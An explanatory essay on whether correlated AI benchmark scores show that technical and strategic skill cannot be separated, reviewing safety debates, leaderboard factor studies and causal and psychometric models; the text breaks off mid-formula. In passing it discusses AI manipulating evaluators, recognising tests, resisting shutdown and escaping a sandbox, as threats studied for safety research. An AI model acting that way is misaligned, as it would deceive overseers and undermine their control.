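# Do correlated benchmark scores show that technical and strategic skill cannot be separated in AI?

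## The claim that technical and strategic skill come together

An AI model that scores high on one test, whether in mathematics, science, programming or another area, tends to score high on most of the others. Some people infer that skills rise together, so nobody will manage to build an AI that is brilliant at science but poor at dealing with people, and any plan that relies on such a system will fail.

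Technical skill is competence at mathematics, science, engineering and programming problems, such as proving a theorem or finding the fault in a program that keeps crashing. Strategic skill is competence at modelling other agents and institutions and planning to get one's way among them. It includes negotiation, persuasion, deception and knowledge of one's own situation. A system uses strategic skill when it bargains with a seller whose lowest price it has to guess, picks the argument most likely to win over a particular committee, or works out that its current task is a test and what the testers hope to see. Some jobs need both kinds of skill. For example, breaking into a company's computer systems may require finding a flaw in the software and tricking an employee into giving up a password.

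Technical and strategic skill both describe what a system can do. Whether it has goals of its own, or would use its strategic skill against the people who run it, is a separate question. Writers on AI risk often discuss skill and motive together under the word "agentic", which they apply to systems that pursue goals over time. Some of their disagreements depend on which of the two they mean.

### Why anyone would want one without the other

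The interest in separating the skills comes from safety research. The 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for more work on systems that do not model human beings. Its example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run the AI on invented city data, and the designs look good, but the engineers must decide how far to trust them.

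If the AI has information about transit but none about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI could not have tailored it to look good. If the AI also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may owe some of its appeal to that model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the mark reflects knowledge of the subject if the student studied the subject, but skill at passing the exam if the student studied past papers. Human judgement is an independent check on an AI's output only to the extent that the AI has not already taken that judgement into account.

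Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programming error reverses the sign of an AI's objective, an AI whose objective concerns puzzles does something strange with puzzles, but one whose objective concerns human preferences may bring about what people least want. Manipulation is a related hazard, because an AI with a good psychological model of people can predict which mistakes they are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant described human modelling as very close to human manipulation in the space of possible designs.

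In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant explained that by "close" he mainly meant hard to tell apart by inspection. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell a machine that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling a machine that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them.

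Hubinger (2020) named this kind of design "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. They would then use transparency tools, which read what a neural network computes internally, to check that the model thinks about nothing outside that sandbox. Such a model would be far less able to trick its operators. Hubinger did not think this settled the safety problem, because the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still have reasons to work against humans, and a model that considers only its sandbox could create other models that consider the world outside it.

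### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that the two skills "come together" may mean any of the following:

- (a) The two skills co-occur in today's models.
- (b) Ordinary training that raises one skill also raises the other.
- (c) No feasible design has technical skill above some level without comparable strategic skill.
- (d) Separation is possible, but it costs performance or money.

Claim (c), the inseparability thesis, is much stronger than (a), but it is easy to move from (a) to (c) without noticing. Hotels with good restaurants tend to have good gyms because expensive hotels pay for both, but a restaurant doesn't need a gym to be good. Similarly, (a) could be true because every large developer works on both skills, even if training on one did nothing for the other. Claim (b) could also be true while (c) is false, because ordinary training might raise both skills while an unusual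 design might still keep them apart.

The claims also require different evidence. A table of scores for existing models is evidence about (a). Testing (b) requires training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on the other. A single working system with high technical skill and little strategic skill would refute (c) for systems at that level, but no number of models with both skills would prove it. Assessing (d) requires an estimate of what separation would cost, and how far (d) differs from (c) in practice depends on that cost. If separation made a system ten times as expensive, a company racing its rivals would treat it as impossible, but a government with time to spare might not.

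Few people dispute (a). The argument is about the other three, and it began well before there were many models to compare.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated on a chat server whether technical and strategic skill come together. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks it is extremely difficult to make advanced AI safe. Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful, partly because he expected the two kinds of skill to be somewhat separable. He found it plausible that people would build AIs that were much better than humans at understanding the world but much less inclined to act on it.

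Yudkowsky replied that people ask for an AI that does X but not Y because they do not see what X and Y have in common. He gave the example of a system that drives red cars. Driving a red car is so similar to driving a blue one that any training process that finds a way to do the first will come very close to finding a way to do the second. A developer might produce a system that can drive blue cars and refuses to, but not one that drives red cars superbly and lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones.

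Yudkowsky's evidence that mathematics and manipulation resemble red and blue cars was mostly about people. Humans prove theorems by reusing mental machinery that once served for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans. They can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" to match their visual cortex. He tried to describe the shared machinery abstractly, as a kind of search that predicts the results of possible actions, scores those results, and looks for the action with the highest score. A mathematician who proves a smaller result on the way to a larger one is choosing steps toward a goal, and so is a politician lining up votes. On this view, a system that becomes good enough at mathematics has most of what it needs for manipulation.

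Ngo drew the opposite conclusion from the human comparison. Humans became general problem-solvers under particular conditions. They had to survive in a harsh environment, in social groups that rewarded the pursuit of power, and each generation had to relearn what its parents knew because so little knowledge fits in the genome. A network trained on mathematics meets none of these conditions. Ngo argued that evolution did very little to fit brains for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world.

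Yudkowsky accepted this as literally true in a broad sense. He then warned, in the remark people most often repeat, that until Ngo understood what the two abilities shared, he would overestimate how much easier the science was and how far one could take it before the ability to take over the world came too. Ngo answered that ignorance also produces the opposite error, because as long as nobody knows how different human capabilities work, people will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example: someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any mind able to see must also hear.

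Each side could point to a bias, but a bias alone does not show how large the error is or which way it runs in this case. An account of the machinery that technical and strategic skill share would settle the question. Ngo asked for one, and Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it before. His description of search is a start, but it fits a chess program, which cannot do politics, as well as it fits a politician.

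His warning also suggests that capabilities lie along a single line, with science at one point and world domination further on, so that anyone who pushes far enough reaches both. If Ngo is right about training, there is no reason to expect a single line, because the order in which skills appear would depend on what the training rewards. Evolution and a mathematics course, for example, reward different things. Ngo applied this to two parts of strategic skill. He thought a system would be unlikely to develop self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI in training, unless something in the training pushed towards it. He said the same of staying on course for weeks at a time. Yudkowsky was less sure that limits in the training would hold. He recalled a language model whose attention window, the text it can take into account at once, worked at about ten times the length its developers had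 trained it on.

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed less about pure mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a non-agentic AI that was superhuman at proving formal theorems, and said that his model of intelligence did not rule it out. Science worried him more, for reasons that he and Ngo worked through together. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to read and judge a scientific result. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model it. An active scientist also has to think up experiments, which is a form of planning. Analysing data that someone else has already collected would fall between proving theorems and doing active science.

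Later that month, Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by noting that AI had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected to need. He predicted that this pattern would continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe, but not with one designing nanomachinery. Since both men allowed for such a proof, it would do little to show which of them was right.

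Of the four claims, Yudkowsky was defending a strong form of (b), along with the belief that (d) demands too much for the time available. He said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little in principle, and that much of his concern was about what happens first, with methods that resemble today's machine learning. He even allowed that developers might avert the default outcome, through work he doubted they would do in time. His position amounts to (c) only if "feasible" means feasible soon and with familiar methods.

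### By-products, usefulness and cost

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines two properties close to strategic skill. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A strategically aware system could work out, roughly as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to prevent people from switching it off, and would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has agentic planning but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

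Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect that developers will end up with systems that have both properties. One is that the properties could appear as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. A system trained on a task with no obvious connection to agency, such as predicting text, might come to plan internally because planning improves its predictions. A system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. Several simple systems might also behave like an agent once someone connects them.

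This by-product argument is the closest Carlsmith's report comes to the inseparability thesis, but he put the most weight on usefulness. Running a company, a political campaign or a series of experiments involves planning with a broad picture of what is going on, and customers will want AI that can do such work. His remaining reason concerns the available techniques. If the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, Carlsmith observed, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay as much for a fireproof one. Training on huge quantities of internet text may create a similar incentive, since it is a good way to make a capable model but makes it hard to keep the model ignorant of people and of its own position among them.

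Usefulness and available techniques both support (d). They are reasons why developers would not bother to separate the skills, though somebody might still be able to. Carlsmith was cautious even about this much. People have often argued that an AI will need the same capability that humans use to do a task, and his impression was that such arguments have a poor track record. He also noted that a company could automate a chief executive's planning with several limited systems: one to propose plans, another to predict earnings, and another to predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. The systems would do the planning only in combination, and people could take over some of the steps.

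Advocates of separation mostly concede that it has drawbacks. Hubinger assessed STEM AI on two criteria. The first, training competitiveness, is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. This depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language, which was still unknown in 2020. The second, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system does the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger thought that its work on protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything another kind of AI would produce, and could help cure major diseases. But a model that must not think about people cannot help with AI alignment, because getting AI systems to do what people intend is partly a problem about people. STEM AI could therefore produce powerful new technology, including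 better means of building dangerous AI, without matching progress on control.

Kumar and Garrabrant listed difficulties of their own. It is hard to tell a machine what to do without giving it some idea of what people want. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the person who set it. Some human ways of thinking may also be the best way to perform certain tasks, and using them may give the machine information about human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant still thought that developers could influence how likely an AI is to develop models of humans. They thought an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to do so than one that learns from human text and video.

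In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah was almost certain that an AI could do some superhuman scientific work without human models, and named AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example. But he would bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without them. He thought learning general reasoning from scratch might take something like a rerun of evolution, whereas people have already written down a great deal of reasoning that an AI could learn from. Shah also preferred to rate human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, where a system's rating depends mainly on its task. He guessed that giving a physics AI human feedback on each step of its work, rather than on the final result, might multiply its information about humans by ten, though he admitted to making up that number. For a marketing AI, it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already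 involves so much information about people.

### What test scores add, and the terms for reading them

These arguments all rest on ideas about how problem-solving works, what training rewards and what customers will pay for. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that abilities were more "correlated" than his opponents imagined, but he was pointing to how widely one model, GPT-3, could generalise. A later, different kind of support comes from comparing the scores of many models. Much of its appeal is that it starts from measurements and requires no theory of minds.

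A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A technical benchmark might be 500 mathematics problems, scored by the percentage answered correctly. A strategic one might be a series of bargaining games, scored by how much money the model ends up with. Because every model faces the same tasks, researchers can compare their scores.

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1, when the scores fall exactly on a descending line, through 0, when there is no straight-line relation, to 1, when they fall exactly on a rising line. For example, four hypothetical models might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 30, 50, 40 and 80 on a bargaining test. The average on each test is 50. Multiplying each model's difference from the average on one test by its difference from the average on the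 other, then adding the results, gives 1,400. Dividing that by the largest total that scores with this much spread could produce, about 1,673, gives an *r* of roughly 0.84. This is a strong correlation, even though the second model scores lower than the third in mathematics and higher in bargaining. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here about 70%.

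Ten or twenty benchmarks form too many pairs to examine one by one, so researchers look for a summary. They first put all the tests on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate. Then they combine each model's scores into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible between models. They limit the overall size of the weights, because larger weights would increase the variation indefinitely. This sum is the first principal component. If it captures most of the variation in the scores, one number per model can nearly replace the whole table.

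In the simple case where every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first principal component captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variation. For ten tests with *r* = 0.8, that is 82%. If the ten tests are uncorrelated, no single component captures more than 10%.

A general factor is a single number per model that accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. Researchers usually estimate it as the first principal component of the scores. The term comes from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. The component is the same whether the correlations come from the nature of problem-solving or from how developers happen to build their models, so it does not show that a model has one general ability that it draws on for every task.

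## What leaderboard studies find

A leaderboard is a public table of models and their scores on one or more benchmarks. Since 2023, several research groups have used leaderboards to measure how closely scores on different tests correlate. They nearly always find strong correlations, though they use different models, tests and methods.

### The correlations

The study with the most models, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used methods from research on human intelligence. Its data came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and post scores. The version published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024 started with 3,862 models. Many were near-copies, because people often download a model, train it a little more and upload the result under a similar name. Counting each copy separately could inflate the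 correlations, so Ilić and Gignac removed models that looked too much alike, which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules about copies, gave very similar results.

The 12 tests form 66 pairs, and every pair correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in humans. Individual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, but their size is a poor guide to how similar two tests are in content. The lowest was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, while a set on algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated at 0.84 with a set on law, business ethics and philosophy. Luck may be part of the reason, because both elementary sets were short and models averaged only about a third correct on four-option questions, where random guessing would get a quarter right.

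Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of ability (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge) beneath a general factor. That model did not fit the data. A model with a general factor and one weaker factor, shared by the reading and knowledge tests, fitted much better. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with usually 40 to 50% in humans.

Part of the difference from humans comes from measurement. Random error weakens correlations, and a model's scores contain little of it because a model does not get tired or distracted and can answer thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also acknowledged that their tests were narrower than a full human intelligence battery, omitting spatial ability, for example, and that this may have made the general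 factor look stronger than it is.

They then compared the general factor with each model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The correlation was 0.54, so a straight-line fit to size explains about 29% of the variation. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Ilić and Gignac's 2024 article leaves open whether this factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that comes from preparation, and uses the neutral term "artificial general ability". Their example of achievement is IBM's Watson, which was designed to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and beat two champions in 2011, but would probably have done badly at other reasoning tasks. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence for language models favours achievement. The distinction matters for the inseparability thesis because, if high scores mostly reflect practice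 on many kinds of task, a model that has practised only some of them could be poor at the rest.

Other studies differ on how dominant the general factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models on HELM, a collection of language tests. The average correlation was 0.56, and three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, summarised the scores better than a single factor did. By contrast, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first principal component explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests.

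These percentages are hard to compare across studies because the methods differ. If every pair of tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had correlated at the average of 0.73, a first principal component would have captured about 75% of the variation. Their figure is lower partly because they assigned some of the variation the tests share to the reading and knowledge factor.

A single factor also appears in newer models on harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level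 science questions. The 75% is the average of the ten squared loadings.

If two tests have only the general factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. τ-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, has a loading of 0.82. Multiplying this by GPQA Diamond's loading gives a predicted correlation of 0.77.

Haznitrama and colleagues saw their result as a weakness of current benchmarks, since we learn little more from ten tests that measure much the same thing than from one. They therefore adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In the second test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. In the third, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and must notice when the rule changes.

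Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. But the picture version of Raven's matrices hardly correlated with that benchmark average (*r* = 0.09). With only ten models, both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.97 for the first and about −0.6 to 0.7 for the second.

One model can far outscore another on one task and fall far behind it on a different task, even when one factor describes most of the variation on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% of the picture puzzles, while Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 49%. But when the task was to find tokens in a picture of eight boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 and Qwen3-VL scored 0.03.

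Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models and ignore the gaps between scores. This suits benchmarks because scores bunch up near 0% when a test is too hard and near 100% when it is too easy. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's web page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and reverses the last two medians in one place. Its newsletter gives 15 benchmarks and the medians in the order stated here. That order also fits Epoch's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

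Some of these correlations are based on very few models. Epoch required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch also warned that the choice of models affects the result. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models released that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which different tests are more likely to rank differently.

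### An index that assumes one ability

Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so there is often no single benchmark that usefully compares an old model with a new one. The index addresses this by adapting item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing used to compare pupils who sat different exams.

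As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model one capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

*score* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where exp is the exponential function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. For example, two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

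Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together by finding values that make the formula match the known scores, without using release dates or training compute. The table of scores can have many gaps because models that have taken overlapping sets of tests link the benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a full table.

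The formula gives each model only one *C*, so it cannot represent a model that is very good at mathematics and very bad at bargaining. The fit would give such a model a middling capability and treat its unusually high and low scores as error. The index is therefore not evidence that models have only one ability, because Epoch assumed this when building it. Ho and colleagues said that the assumption is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single number with four.

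The formula's accuracy is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation, although it had been fitted to those same scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different skills.

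They also compared the index with the METR time horizon, which is not part of it. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. One number per model can therefore predict performance on tasks that the index did not include. But METR's tasks were mostly about software, so here technical tests were predicting another technical test.

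### What the tests measure

These correlations are direct evidence about strategic skill only if some of the tests measure it. A benchmark counts as strategic here if it scores some part of that skill, such as bargaining, persuasion, bluffing or recognising a test. The table applies this standard to the studies whose tests are listed in full and to the current version of Epoch's index, as described in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

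| Study | What the tests cover | Closest to a strategic test | Number of strategic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 12 tests | Mathematics, general and professional knowledge, reading history passages, common sense | Marketing questions in a knowledge test | 0 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 10 tests | Science, mathematics, programming, academic knowledge, long documents, following instructions, customer service | τ-Bench | 0 |
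| Ho and colleagues, 38 tests | Mathematics, programming, science, common sense, images and video, computer use, games, fiction | The Agent Company, a set of office tasks | 0 |
| Epoch AI, current index, 59 tests | Much the same, with more long programming and office tasks | DTBench, a set of decision theory questions | 0, or 1 on a loose reading |

Epoch drew the 15 benchmarks in its rank correlations from the same collection as the index. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for social or strategic tasks.

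Some of the zeros are judgement calls, and DTBench has the best claim to be an exception. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 scored multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. Answering them requires reasoning about other agents, which is part of strategic skill. But the model never has to deal with another agent, let alone one that is trying to mislead it.

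In LMCA, another benchmark in the index, models rate arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. According to Epoch AI, the score depends on how closely a model's ratings match experts' ratings. A good persuader needs to know both which arguments are sound and which will move a particular audience, but LMCA doesn't test the second skill.

Games are another possible exception. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. That move is the same whoever the opponent is, so the model does not have to work out what the opponent believes or wants. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model repeatedly plays a board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether it learns from experience. τ-Bench and The Agent Company include simulated people, such as customers and colleagues, but these people mostly want the model to succeed, and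 the score reflects whether it finishes the job.

On a strict count, the current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) contains no tests of strategic skill. It includes four versions or levels of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but no test of negotiation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The main index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to make the cybersecurity version. A version for strategic skill would need a similar effort.

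These studies mainly show that technical tests correlate with one another, and also with tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. They do not report a correlation between technical and strategic skill because they include no strategic scores.

### The case for reading the results as support for inseparability

A supporter of the inseparability thesis can accept that count and still find support in the results, because strategic skill is made up partly of abilities that benchmarks do test. A negotiator has to understand what the other side has written, keep track of a long exchange, work out the consequences of an offer and plan several steps ahead. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the loadings were 0.88 for reasoning over long documents, 0.86 for following instructions and 0.82 for customer service. If the components of strategic skill rise with technical skill, strategic skill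 probably does too.

The correlations have also held up as the range of tests has grown. In Epoch AI's data, the correlation between benchmarks falls only from 0.79 within categories such as mathematics, programming and general reasoning to 0.68 across them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls it odd that a single dimension dominates the data when benchmarks are supposed to measure different things (the "Claudiness" of the title is a smaller second component).

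The pattern also appears outside technical tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creative work and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. That factor comes from creative tasks alone, so it does not show that creative and technical skill are correlated. But it makes a general factor harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of mathematics and programming tests. Given the results so far, it is reasonable to expect that a new test of bargaining or persuasion would also correlate with the existing ones.

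That bet concerns only whether the skills occur together. To argue that they can't be separated, a supporter can point to how few exceptions have turned up. The studies cover hundreds of models from developers with different budgets, customers and priorities. Some models are better at programming than their other scores would suggest, and some are worse with images, but a single number for each model still predicts its score fairly well on most benchmarks. If technical skill could easily develop without the others, some developer might be expected to have produced a badly lopsided model by accident.

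Yudkowsky's account of shared machinery, which he gave before most of these scores existed, would explain why very different tests rank models in nearly the same order. If theorem-proving and persuasion use a common search, training that improved it would raise scores on tests of both. Anyone who thinks the skills can be separated needs another explanation for the similar rankings.

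## What a correlation across models can and cannot show about one model

Very different tests could rank models in nearly the same order because technical and strategic skill depend on shared mechanisms. A larger training budget could also produce this pattern by improving the two skills through separate mechanisms. The scores may not distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters to a developer who wants technical skill alone.

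### Different causes, same correlation

Let *C* be a cause that varies between models, such as training compute. Let *T* and *S* be each model's technical and strategic scores. All three are standardised, which means rescaled so that the average across models is 0 and the variance is 1. Suppose that

*T* = 0.9*C* + *u*

*S* = 0.9*C* + *v*

*u* is everything else that affects the technical score, such as the quality of the mathematics data, and *v* is everything else that affects the strategic score, such as practice at bargaining. Both average 0, and *u*, *v* and *C* are independent of one another. *C* contributes 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance in each score, so *u* and *v* each contribute the remaining 0.19. Each therefore has a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44.

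The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. Multiplying *T* by *S* gives 0.81*C*² + 0.9*Cv* + 0.9*Cu* + *uv*. The average of *C*² is 1, and the last three terms average zero because *C*, *u* and *v* are independent. *T* and *S* therefore correlate at 0.81, although neither affects the other.

The partial correlation controlling for *C* is (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.19 = 0. Among models with the same compute, a high technical score would not help predict the strategic score.

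With ordinary training, a developer with enough compute for *C* = 2 would produce a model with both scores around 1.8. Suppose the developer leaves out all practice at bargaining and most text about people, and this lowers *v* to −3 without affecting *u*. The strategic score falls to −1.2, well below average, and the technical score stays at 1.8.

In a second account, technical skill itself produces strategic skill:

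*S* = 0.81*T* + *w*

where *w* is luck that no developer controls, with a variance of 0.34. The correlation is again 0.81. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the whole pattern of scores is the same as before. But a developer who wants a technical score of 1.8 now gets a strategic score of about 1.5 on average, whatever data they leave out. The only way to lower it is to break the link, by finding a design in which technical skill no longer produces strategic skill. The inseparability thesis holds that above some level no such design is feasible.

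Strategic skill could instead cause technical skill, with *T* = 0.81*S* + luck. A developer could then suppress strategic skill, but lowering it from average to −3 would also lower technical skill by about 2.4 points.

Researchers can distinguish these accounts by intervening on a model, but not by comparing *T* and *S* across models, however many they include. If they give one model extra mathematics training that raises *T* by 1, the common-cause account predicts no change in *S*, while the account in which *T* produces *S* predicts a rise of 0.81. To test whether strategic skill supports technical skill, they would have to suppress *S* and see whether *T* falls.

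Knowing each model's compute, *C*, would also help distinguish the two accounts. After controlling for *C*, the correlation between *T* and *S* is zero in the common-cause account, but about 0.52 if *T* produces *S* and *C* affects *S* only through *T*. In practice, if *C* is measured imperfectly, some correlation remains even when the common cause explains all of it.

We should not expect lopsided models to turn up by accident, even if the common-cause account is right and a developer who tried could separate the skills easily. With a correlation of 0.81, a model two standard deviations above average in technical skill has about a 1 in 350 chance of being below average in strategic skill. Only about 14 of 600 models would be at least that strong technically, so the most likely number of exceptions is zero.

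*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tried to go beyond the correlation using statistics alone. It distinguished between two kinds of general factor: a statistical one, which could come from shared training text or from later models being better at everything, and a mechanistic one, which reflects shared machinery. It then removed the general factor and compared the remaining correlations in models from two periods. Among four benchmarks, four of the six pairs were negatively correlated in both periods. The paper interpreted the stable part of the pattern as a sign of real divisions inside the models, though its overall conclusion was mixed.

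The two periods contained only eight and seven models. The negative signs also come largely from the method. Removing a component that weights all tests equally leaves each model with remainders that add up to zero, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on another. With five tests whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation between remainders must be −0.25. The paper's five-benchmark analysis, where the weights were nearly equal, found −0.24. Developers who keep the same habits could also produce a pattern that lasts from one period to the next.

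### General factors without a general ability

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate because all the tests draw on one general ability. He later argued that such an ability would make each column in the table of correlations a multiple of every other, and he treated this pattern as proof that the ability exists.

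In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) produced the pattern with dice. He imagined ten tests that depended on 145 small factors, each represented by a die. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards several tests, but at most five. A pupil's score on a test was the total of its dice. Two tests correlated to the extent that they shared dice. For example, one test with 20 dice and another with 21 had five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

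Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although no factor was common to all the tests. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand pupils to have any hope of distinguishing his arrangement from one with a true general factor. He added that this did not disprove general ability, because the mathematics left the question open.

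Spearman objected that Thomson had chosen which dice each test shared. In the later version of Thomson's theory, now called sampling theory, each test draws at random on a large pool of small components, or "bonds". If one test uses a fraction *p* of the pool and another uses a fraction *q*, they share a fraction *pq*, and their expected correlation is √(*pq*).

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the skills can be partly separated. Suppose the pool has 100 components and that technical and strategic tests each use 81 of them, which gives a correlation of 0.81. They would share about 66 components, leaving about 15 that only the strategic tests use. A developer could remove those 15 without reducing technical skill, but they are only 19% of the components that strategic skill uses. The effect would depend on how the components combine. If their contributions add up, the model would keep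 most of its strategic skill, but if bargaining needs every one of its components, removing a single one would disable it.

The formula also assumes that components vary independently of one another across models. If extra compute improves all of them, even tests that share few components will correlate strongly, and the correlation will overstate their overlap.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objected that bonds that can contribute to any problem are just general ability cut into pieces. He added that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so something has to coordinate the components, and this coordination would itself be part of general intelligence. His second objection brings sampling theory closer to Yudkowsky's position, because if theorem-proving and negotiation use the same coordinator, a developer can't remove it without losing both skills.

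*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. Its analogy is a group of lakes, some of which are better than others in every respect, with clearer water, more fish and more kinds of plant. An ecologist would not have to assume a general "lake factor" to explain this, because each of these things may support the others. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory.

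In the mathematical version, each ability *i* grows until it reaches

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*

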